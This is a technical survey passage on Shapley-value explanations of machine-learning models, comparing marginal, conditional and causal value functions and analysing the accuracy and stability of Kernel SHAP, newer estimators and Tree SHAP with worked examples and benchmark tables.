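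Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object to evaluating a model on hybrid inputs made by splicing rows together. A model learns from real inputs, and training doesn't control what it outputs on other kinds of data. Shapley values computed from hybrids can therefore depend heavily on outputs that nobody checked or intended to use. Evaluating the model on hybrids also lets someone make its explanations misleading.

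Frye and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial data with 20 features. In an ordinary row, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five are close to one value and the rest to the other. They trained a detector that identified every outlier, and counted an explanation as wrong if the first five features did not get the five largest Shapley values. With the marginal function, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional function had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

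This happens because the calculation splices rows together. For example, it may keep features 6 to 10 of an outlier, all close to 1, and fill in the others from a random row. Half the time that row consists of zeros, so the hybrid mixes zeros and ones and the detector flags it. Features 6 to 10 then get some credit for an alarm that the splicing caused.

This is good evidence because the correct answer comes from how the researchers built the data, not from either value function. But the data are unusual in that only a broken correlation makes a row an outlier. A defender of the marginal function could also reply that the detector does flag the hybrids, so the attributions accurately describe its behavior, though in a region where no one uses it.

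Another advantage of conditional values is that they measure how much a feature reveals about the outcome. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no features, mostly about other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the original model's conditional values averaged over the data. If a model gives the true probability of an outcome, its conditional v(S) is the probability of that outcome given the features in S. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional values throughout, on the grounds that the baseline and marginal versions put too much weight on a model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data.

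### How far the values move apart

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a setup in which we can calculate the divergence exactly. The model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ.

The marginal values of x₂ and x₃ are 2 and 3 for any ρ. The conditional values depend on ρ, because knowing that x₂ is 1 shifts the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ. So x₂ adds 2 + 3ρ if it joins before x₃ and 2 − 2ρ if it joins after. Its conditional value is the average, 2 + ρ/2, and the same calculation for x₃ gives 3 − ρ/2.

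| Correlation | Marginal values of x₂ and x₃ | Conditional values of x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 3 | 2.25 and 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 and 3 | 2.45 and 2.55 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Chen and colleagues simulated this case. They found that correlation spreads credit between the correlated features, and that sampled estimates of the conditional values converge more slowly as the correlation increases.

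Aas and colleagues ran a larger set of simulations. In one, three normally distributed features had pairwise correlations from 0 to 0.98, and a linear model predicted their sum. Kernel SHAP, which assumes independence, worked well at zero correlation, but once the correlation exceeded 0.05, every method that estimated conditional distributions came closer to the true conditional values. In another simulation, with ten skewed features and a model made of decision trees, Kernel SHAP's average error per attribution was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best conditional estimator.

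These "errors" are distances from the conditional values, which the researchers took as the truth. Janzing and colleagues instead used linear models and took each feature's weight times its distance from its mean as the correct attribution. That formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, and they found that marginal estimates came closer to it. Both sets of experiments show how much the choice between conditional and marginal values matters, but neither can show which is right.

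The difference can also be large on real data. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The two methods gave similar values for features nearly independent of the rest, but very different values for strongly dependent ones.

They also sorted the features into 12 groups of related ones and added up the attributions in each, but this did not remove the conflict. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional estimates lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP. Grouping does remove the conflict in the simple examples, where the two identical columns together get 0.5 with either function, and x₂ and x₃ together always get 5.

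### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional functions should depend on the user's purpose. They describe the marginal function as "true to the model" and the conditional function as "true to the data", and support each description with an experiment.

In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

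This result was guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so moving a feature to its average changes them by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. The experiment still shows how much an applicant could lose by following the other ranking. But it changes one feature while holding the others fixed, and a real applicant who pays off a debt may change several at once.

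The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. If the lasso drops one of the 40 and keeps a correlated gene instead, the dropped gene gets a marginal value of zero, but its conditional value still gives it part of the credit.

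Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, gave a similar benefit. When both models were explained with marginal values, the elastic net recovered more of the true genes. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

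In a third dataset, the same attribution can be seen as a fault or a benefit. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some importance, and gave the other features less than when body mass index was left off the list of features to explain. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that the model uses a feature its designers excluded. Chen and colleagues reply that the result can expose a model that depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features. Both are right, and the auditor has to know which function produced the values. Chen and colleagues concede, however, that a simple analysis of correlations could also find the indirect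 dependence.

### Adding causal structure

Unlike correlation, causation usually runs in only one direction. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, uses causal knowledge to explain individual predictions. The example with two identical columns shows what this knowledge changes under the causal value function defined above.

If x₁ causes x₂, or some third factor causes both, then setting x₂ to 1 has no effect on x₁. The output still averages 0.5, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, as with the marginal function. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each feature gets 0.25, as with the conditional function. The credit to x₂ is then easy to defend, because changing x₂ in the world would change the prediction.

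Asymmetric Shapley values use causal order differently. As *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) explains, they allow only coalitions that respect the order, so an effect can't be present without its cause. With conditional values and x₂ as the cause, x₂ must join first, so it gets the full 0.5 and x₁, the only feature the model uses, gets nothing. This method gives up the symmetry axiom to credit root causes.

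Both approaches need a causal diagram of the features, which nobody has for most datasets. A mistaken arrow in the diagram changes the attributions, and readers can't detect the error from the attributions alone.

### Estimating conditional values

The conditional function requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones for every coalition, though it needs no causal diagram. Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate this distribution. One assumes that the features are jointly normal, which gives a formula for the conditional distribution. A second keeps each feature's own distribution and models only the dependence between features as normal. A third weights the training rows by how closely their present features match the input's. The third worked well for small coalitions, but the other two were better for larger ones, where few rows closely match the input,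 so the researchers recommend combining the methods.

Frye and colleagues train one neural network to fill in absent features realistically and another to estimate v(S) directly by predicting the model's output from the present features. The second approach is less flexible but more stable.

Many more estimators have been developed since. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) examines when to use each method, and *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that offers many of them in R and Python. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks already trained on many other tables, which can make predictions for a new table without training from scratch.

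Users still can't easily tell how far to trust estimates of conditional Shapley values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that neither shapr nor xplainfi, a package for measuring importance over a whole dataset, gives these values confidence intervals that are proven reliable. The paper aims to provide them for whole-dataset importance. Practice is also split between the marginal and conditional functions. Recent versions of SHAP's software for tree models use the marginal function by default, according to the same paper, but the paper on tabular foundation models calls the conditional function standard.

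### Settling the choice for a given use

The choice of function depends on the question. The marginal function fits when a lender's engineer wants to know whether the program reads a postcode, as does a baseline function if there is a natural applicant for comparison. A regulator who wants to know how much a postcode reveals about the lender's decisions needs the conditional function. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help needs the causal function or, better, a direct estimate of the effect of that one change.

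Measurement can reduce some of the remaining doubt. An analyst can compute both marginal and conditional values for a sample of predictions, and if they nearly agree, the choice between them hardly matters. If they don't, the analyst can look at the hybrid inputs used to compute the marginal values and ask an expert in the field how many of them could exist. The analyst can also test a conditional estimator by hiding some features of real cases, estimating the model's output from the rest, and comparing the estimate with the actual output. The true conditional average has the smallest expected squared error, so the better of two estimators is the one with the smaller squared error on enough new cases.

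No such test exists for the causal function when the analyst has only a table of observations. The two identical columns will look the same whether x₁ causes x₂ or x₂ causes x₁, however many rows we collect. Deciding whether the attributions should be 0.5 and 0 or 0.25 each would take an experiment that changes one of the features, or outside knowledge of how the data came about.

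## Kernel SHAP and the assumptions behind its estimates

The value function determines the Shapley values, but computing them exactly means evaluating every coalition of features, which is impractical for a model with more than about 20 features. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of coalitions and estimates all the Shapley values at once by linear regression. It only needs to run the model, so it works for any model that returns a number.

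The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the input to explain, which gives v for the full coalition. Run it on every background row and average the outputs, which gives v for the empty coalition.
2. Draw a coalition at random.
3. Compute v for this coalition by filling in the absent features from each background row in turn and averaging the model's outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
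5. Fit an additive model to the results by weighted least squares, on the condition that its coefficients sum to the prediction minus the average output. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The number of model runs is roughly the number of coalitions times the number of background rows. With 1,024 coalitions and 100 rows, explaining one prediction takes about 102,400 runs.

### The weights

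The weights in step 5 make the regression return Shapley values instead of some other summary. For M features and a coalition of size s, Lundberg and Lee use the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. This function is called the Shapley kernel. With four features, a coalition of one feature has weight 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, a coalition of two has 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125, and a coalition of three has 0.25 again. LIME gives the most weight to samples close to the original input, whereas the Shapley kernel weights a coalition with one feature present as heavily as a coalition with one feature absent.

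For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. Any error at these two points would make the total error infinite, so the fitted model has to match them exactly. Software drops them from the regression and imposes two constraints instead. The first requires the constant φ₀ to equal the average output over the background data. The second, completeness, requires φ₀ plus all the coefficients to equal the prediction.

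Software can apply the weights by sampling coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel and then weighting the samples equally in the regression. Lundberg and Lee explain the link to regression by noting that a Shapley value is the difference between two weighted averages, one over coalitions with the feature and one over coalitions without it, and that an average is a least-squares fit. While preparing their paper, they found that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

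### A check on the profit game

In the profit game from Lundberg and Lee's user study, three men, A, B and C, have scores of 5, 4 and 0, and a group earns the highest score among its members. The men's shares of the profit are a, b and c. With three features, coalitions of one and of two both have weight 1/3, so the six coalitions that remain in the regression count equally.

| Coalition | Profit | Sum of shares when a = 3, b = 2, c = 0 |
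|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 5 | 3 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |

The shares must sum to 5, so we can write a + b as 5 − c, a + c as 5 − b, and b + c as 5 − a. The six squared errors then add up to

2(a − 3)² + 2(b − 2)² + 2c² + 16

The smallest possible value is 16, at a = 3, b = 2 and c = 0, which are the same Shapley values that averaging over orders gave earlier. The additive model is off by $2 on four of the six coalitions, so the regression can return exact Shapley values even when it fits the game badly.

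### Where the estimate can go wrong

Kernel SHAP's estimates converge to the marginal Shapley values, which generally differ from the conditional values when features are dependent. For an analyst who wants conditional values, a larger sample reduces the variance of the estimates but doesn't correct this error.

Sampling the background data is another source of error. In the model that adds €3,000 per square metre, a 50-square-metre flat should get −€30,000 for its floor area if the mean floor area is 60 square metres. If the standard deviation is 20 square metres, the average of 100 randomly drawn flats typically misses the true mean by about 2 square metres, which puts the attribution off by about €6,000. With 1,600 flats, the error is typically about €1,500. Evaluating more coalitions doesn't reduce this error, because every coalition uses the same background rows. The error disappears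 if the analyst deliberately chooses a reference group and uses all of it, because the attribution is then defined relative to that group.

Sampling coalitions adds its own error. Suppose we sample only two coalitions in the profit game, A alone and B alone. The regression can match both exactly with a = 5 and b = 4, but the constraint then forces c to be −4, even though C answered no questions and never changes the profit.

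These three shares still sum to 5. Checking the sum can reveal a poor approximation of Integrated Gradients but not of Kernel SHAP, because Kernel SHAP's regression forces the shares to add up to the required total, however few coalitions it uses.

### What a penalty does

Kernel SHAP's software can add a penalty on the size of the regression coefficients, usually the lasso penalty, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This reduces noise when the model uses only a few of its features. But the theorem linking the regression to Shapley values applies only without a penalty, so the penalized estimate may differ from the Shapley values even if it uses every coalition.

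For example, suppose an analyst limits the explanation of the profit game to one feature and the procedure keeps A. The constraint gives A the full $5, and B gets zero instead of $2. A zero from a penalized run can therefore mean that the feature has no effect, or only that the procedure dropped it.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* how unstable this selection can be. They explained neural networks trained on heart-rhythm records with 278 features and set Kernel SHAP to keep ten. Two runs on the same patient and model shared only about five of their ten features on average, and their top three features differed in roughly 80% of comparisons.

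### Early evidence for the regression

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP, with a lasso, to LIME and the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They used two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100. For one input to each tree, they estimated a single feature's attribution with increasing numbers of model runs, repeating the calculation 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than the older sampling method to reach similar accuracy, especially with the lasso penalty, while LIME could converge to quite different values.

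Two inputs and two small trees provide little evidence, and a lasso does well when 97 of 100 features have no effect. But the general finding has held up. In a 2026 benchmark of eight games, a later version of the regression had 3 to 16 times less squared error than sampling random feature orders, with the same number of coalition evaluations.

### Bias, variance and pairs

In 2017, nobody had shown how many coalitions Kernel SHAP needs, or whether its estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average to the true values over many runs. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) studied both questions. The regression uses the same sample of coalitions to compute a matrix that records how often each pair of features occurs together and a vector that depends on the model's outputs. It is hard to prove anything about the estimate's average because the estimate is the inverse of that matrix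 multiplied by the vector.

The true matrix can be calculated without running the model, so Covert and Lee built a second estimator that uses it and samples only the vector. They proved that this estimator is unbiased, but on their four datasets it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as ordinary Kernel SHAP to reach the same accuracy. Nearly all the error of both estimators was variance, the scatter between runs, and the bias of ordinary Kernel SHAP was negligible.

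One reason for this is clear when the game is purely additive. Ordinary Kernel SHAP then fits the sampled coalitions perfectly and returns the exact Shapley values once it has enough of them. The unbiased version combines an exact matrix with a noisy vector, so its answer still varies from run to run.

Covert and Lee's most useful change was to evaluate every sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all other features. This cut the number of samples Kernel SHAP needed by a factor of nine on average (range 2.5 to 14). In the profit game, A alone earns 5, and B and C together earn 4. Because the constraint requires a + b + c = 5, the regression fits a to 5 and 5 − a to 4, and the best fit is a = 3. Pairing B with the coalition of A and C gives b = 2 in the same way, which leaves c = 0, so two pairs are enough for the exact answer here.

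*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) later gave the full explanation of why pairing helps. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The even part contributes nothing to a Shapley value. Whatever a feature adds to the even part when it joins a coalition S, it subtracts when it joins the coalition of all the other features outside S. The Shapley formula gives the two changes equal weight, so they cancel. Pairing makes the regression fit the even and odd parts separately, so the even part can no longer distort the estimate.

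Covert and Lee also proposed sampling until the largest standard deviation among the estimates is below some fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. In the profit game that gap is $3, so sampling would stop once the largest standard deviation fell below 3 cents. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, which lets the software forecast how long sampling will take and attach a confidence interval to each value. The interval is calculated with v held fixed, so it includes uncertainty from sampling coalitions but not from the choice of background rows.

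### Leverage SHAP

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel, a reasonable choice but not one derived from the goal of accurate estimates. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) replaced the kernel with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each data point matters to a regression. Calculating a score for each of 2ⁿ coalitions would normally be infeasible, but they proved that a coalition's score is one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size.

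Leverage SHAP therefore draws a size between 1 and n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. This matches the Shapley formula, which also gives every size the same total weight. With 100 features, coalitions with only one feature present or only one absent make up about 20% of Kernel SHAP's draws and 2% of Leverage SHAP's. Leverage SHAP reweights the coalitions so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values. It also pairs each coalition with its complement and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

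In return, Musco and Witter can guarantee its accuracy. With a number of coalition evaluations proportional to

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

the regression error over all the coalitions is, with probability 1 − δ, at most 1 + ε times the smallest error possible. It follows that the squared error of the attributions is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. Here γ measures how badly an additive model fits the game. It is zero for a purely additive game and about 1.7 for the profit game, so at ε = 0.1 the guarantee would allow a squared error of 17% there.

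The guarantee shows that the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of features, rather than doubling with each added feature. It is less useful for planning a particular run, because the formula leaves out a constant and a user doesn't know γ in advance. Musco and Witter found that estimates get worse in practice as γ rises. They also note that a 2025 paper led by Tyler Chen has since proved comparable guarantees for Kernel SHAP itself.

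They compared three estimators with a budget of ten coalition evaluations per feature. The table gives the average squared error as a share of the sum of the squared Shapley values:

| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | SHAP library's Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

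The square root of each number gives the typical error as a share of the attributions' overall size. On the Communities data, this was 34% for basic Kernel SHAP, 15% for the library's version and 12% for Leverage SHAP. Most of the gain comes from pairing and from not repeating coalitions, both of which the library's version already does. Pairing alone cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more. The test used only ensembles of decision trees, because their exact Shapley values are quick to compute and can be compared with the estimates.

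### Estimators of 2025 and 2026

Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP both fit an additive model to the sampled coalitions. Newer methods fit a more flexible model and then compute its Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to the regression. Regression MSR, the method of *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits an ensemble of decision trees. The ensemble may never match the game exactly, so the method also estimates the Shapley values of the difference between them and adds these to the ensemble's values. *ShaplEIG* (2026) points out that without such a correction, the estimate might not reach the true values even when every coalition has been evaluated.

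Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the interactions that matter, and then fits a polynomial to the odd part only. They compared 11 estimators at roughly 100 coalition evaluations per feature. These are the mean squared errors of five of them on four of the eight games:

| | DistilBERT | Cancer | NHANES | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 14 | 30 | 79 | 101 |
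| Coalition evaluations | 1,440 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 |
| Random orders | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |
| Regression MSR | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |

The models' outputs have different scales, so only errors in the same column are comparable. OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four games with 60 or more features. At least one other method beat it on each of the four smaller games. For example, Regression MSR had a lower error on DistilBERT, a small language model. PolySHAP has no entry for the larger games because the number of products it has to fit grows too quickly with the number of features.

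All these methods decide how to draw coalitions before they see any outputs, and they treat every feature alike. ShaplEIG chooses each coalition based on earlier results. It keeps a statistical model of the whole game, including its uncertainty about every coalition, and picks the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Updating that model after every evaluation can take hours or even days. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) model only the odd part of the game and update less often, and they report the same accuracy with up to 1,634 times less overhead. In their measurements, choosing coalitions this way takes less total computing time than the fixed schemes once a single evaluation takes a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough, though each prediction then still takes several minutes.

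Witter is an author of the Leverage SHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG papers, and each paper tests its own method, so an independent benchmark would be useful. The improvements also reduce only the error from sampling coalitions. Without that error, the estimates would still depend on the background rows and the value function.

### Running the same explanation twice

Hwang and colleagues measured how much an explanation changes when it is run again. They used four tabular datasets with 8 to 16 features and five types of model, from a single decision tree to neural networks. In each case they kept the trained model and the input fixed, drew five sets of 100 background rows (the number many SHAP tutorials use), and compared the resulting attributions in all ten pairs. In separate runs, they retrained the model and kept the explainer's settings the same.

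These are the results for one of the neural networks, FT-Transformer, with randomly drawn background rows:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top three features | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments, the most important feature differed across the five runs for 68% of the borrowers. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation, and on this dataset confident predictions sometimes had less stable explanations than uncertain ones.

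The study also measured the Euclidean distance between attributions. The share of pairs whose distance exceeded the study's threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Suppose two features get 0.050 and 0.048 in one run, and 0.047 and 0.051 in the next. They have swapped places, but the distance is only about 0.004. The study calculated its threshold by assuming that a total attribution of 0.4 is spread randomly over the features. With 16 features the threshold is about 0.13, so attributions can change order many times without the distance coming near it.

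A defender of SHAP could argue that the swap in this example doesn't matter because the two features are practically tied, and this is true of many of the changes. But SHAP results are usually shown as a ranked list without margins of error, so readers can't tell a tie from a clear lead. Some of the changes are also large, as the loan applicant below shows.

Some of the results help separate error caused by the choice of background rows from error caused by sampling coalitions. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and the budget covered all 1,024 coalitions, so its instability probably comes from the background rows. The share of pairs with different top threes fell from 49% to 19% when the background grew from 100 rows to 1,600. On Diabetes, using the entire training set as background and all 256 coalitions reduced the disagreement to zero. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, and each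 run used at most 1,024 of them. With the neural networks, the top three still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons when the background was the entire training set, so coalition sampling is the likely cause. Hwang and colleagues are more cautious about causes, because they could not control all the randomness inside the software.

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer, but on the two large ones it caused less.

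One way to reduce variation between runs is to summarise the background data with K-means clustering, which produces almost the same explanation every time. However, the clusters are a different background from the full training data, and repeating the run can't reveal an error that every run shares. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons with K-means, against 6% with randomly drawn rows.

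### What to report

To check a Kernel SHAP estimate, another analyst needs to be able to repeat it. They need the trained model, the exact output explained (a probability and a logit give different attributions), and the method used to fill in absent features. They also need the background rows, or at least their number and how the original analyst chose them, as well as the number of coalitions, the sampling scheme and any penalty. A random seed is useful but not enough, since Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed setting did not affect which coalitions it sampled.

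The attributions also need a measure of their spread. Hwang and colleagues suggest a summary of several runs, and give one for a German Credit applicant whom the model considered a bad risk with 94% probability:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
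| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. For this applicant, no feature did, and existing credits appeared to matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the run.

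Five runs take five times as much computation as one, so it makes sense to direct that computation at the larger source of error. With ten features or fewer, an analyst can evaluate all the coalitions, of which there are at most 1,024, and should use any further model runs for more background rows. With many more features, an analyst can find out which error is larger by repeating the calculation twice, once with the same background rows and new coalitions, and once with the same coalitions and new rows.

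## Tree SHAP and the assumptions behind its exact values

Kernel SHAP uses only a model's outputs, so with many features it has to sample coalitions. If the model is a decision tree, an algorithm can use the tree's structure to compute the Shapley values without sampling. A decision tree sends an input through a series of splits, such as "is the floor area below 60 square metres?", until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Random forests average the outputs of many trees, gradient-boosted models add them up, and both are among the most accurate models for tabular data.

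A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the input reaches it and zero otherwise. Shapley values are additive, so one can compute them for each leaf separately and sum them over leaves and then trees. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it, so every other feature is a null player in that leaf's game. A leaf eight splits deep therefore involves at most eight features, however many the dataset has.

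### The path-dependent algorithm

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the original Tree SHAP algorithm, now called path-dependent. To find v(S), the algorithm works down from the top of the tree. If a split tests a feature in S, it follows the branch that the input takes. If the feature is not in S, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that went down it. The trained model stores the row counts behind these weights, so the algorithm needs no background data.

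Suppose a leaf with value c lies behind three splits on different features, and the input passes all three. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the shares of training rows that continue towards the leaf at each split. In the leaf's game, a present feature contributes a factor of 1 and an absent one a factor of z. The leaf therefore adds the following amount to the first feature's Shapley value:

c × (1 − z₁) × [ (1/3) z₂z₃ + (1/6)(z₂ + z₃) + 1/3 ]

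The terms in the square brackets cover the coalitions with neither, one and both of the other features. The algorithm needs only one number for each size of coalition, here z₂z₃, z₂ + z₃ and 1. For a path with 30 features, it computes each feature's attribution from 30 numbers instead of going through about 537 million coalitions.

The EXTEND step updates these numbers each time the path tests a new feature. At the leaf, the UNWIND step removes one feature at a time, because a feature's attribution depends on coalitions of the other features. UNWIND also prevents double counting when a path tests the same feature twice. If the input fails a split on the path, that feature's presence rules out the leaf, and −z₁ replaces 1 − z₁ in the formula.

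Tree SHAP runs in O(TLD²) time, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. The D² factor arises because each leaf has up to D features to unwind, and unwinding each one takes up to D steps. Applying the Shapley formula directly would take O(TL2ᴹ) time for M features. Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

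*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compared Tree SHAP with sampling on a kidney disease dataset with 333 features. For its experiments, sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to reduce the noise to an acceptable level, and more than three years for interaction values. The paper also checked Tree SHAP against the slow algorithm on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

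### The version that uses background data

*Explainable AI for Trees* also introduced a version that computes marginal Shapley values from background data. It compares the input with one background row at a time and averages the results.

The algorithm sends the input and the background row down the tree together, following a single branch as long as both rows take it. If they take different branches, it explores both and records which row supplies the tested feature on each side. If the path tests that feature again, the algorithm uses the value from the recorded row.

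Suppose that reaching a leaf with value c requires u features from the input and w from the background row. Only coalitions that contain all of the u features and none of the w features reach this leaf. Each of the u features therefore gets

c × (u − 1)! × w! / (u + w)!

and each of the w features gets

−c × u! × (w − 1)! / (u + w)!

Suppose a model returns 1 if two features, x₁ and x₂, are both 1, and returns 0 otherwise. We explain its output for the input (1, 1), using 100 training rows as the background. For the background row (0, 0), the only leaf with a nonzero value is reached only when both features come from the input, so u = 2 and w = 0, and each feature gets 1/2.

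| Background row | Number of rows | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This version does a constant amount of work at each node, so it takes O(TRL) time for R background rows. The experiments in *Explainable AI for Trees* used 200 rows. If the analyst draws these rows from a larger dataset, the attributions have the same background error as in Kernel SHAP, but no error from sampling coalitions. In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) later gave what they describe as the first full proof that the algorithm works.

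The background version can also explain a transformed output, such as a probability instead of log odds, but only approximately. For each background row, it uses Deep SHAP's rule of dividing the change in log odds among the features and rescaling the shares to sum to the change in probability. Suppose the log odds start at 0, one feature adds 4 and another adds 1. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993. Rescaling gives the features 0.395 and 0.099, while their exact Shapley values for the probability are 0.372 and 0.121.

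### Four exact answers

The path-dependent algorithm gives different attributions for the same model and input. Suppose the tree splits on x₁ first. Of the 100 training rows, 50 have x₁ = 1, and 40 of those have x₂ = 1. The four outputs are:

- With neither feature present, both splits are averaged, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- With only x₁ present, the algorithm follows x₁ = 1 and averages the second split, which gives 0.8.
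- With only x₂ present, it averages the first split and follows x₂ = 1, which gives 0.5.
- With both present, the output is 1.

So x₁ adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, an average of 0.45. For x₂ the amounts are 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.15. If the tree tests x₂ first, the same steps give different numbers:

| Value function | v with only x₁ | v with only x₂ | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
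|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₁ split first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| Path-dependent, x₂ split first | 0.7 | 0.571 | 0.364 | 0.236 |
| Marginal | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.571 | 0.414 | 0.186 |

Each of the four rows contains exact Shapley values for a different value function. The attributions sum to 0.6 in every row, so an analyst could not tell from the sum which function the software used.

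The two middle columns show where the path-dependent numbers come from. When the tree splits on x₁ first, v with only x₁ present matches the conditional function, because the counts at the second split come only from rows where x₁ is 1. But v with only x₂ present matches the marginal function, because the counts at the first split come from all rows, regardless of x₂. The algorithm therefore accounts for a correlation in only one direction, and the order of the splits determines which.

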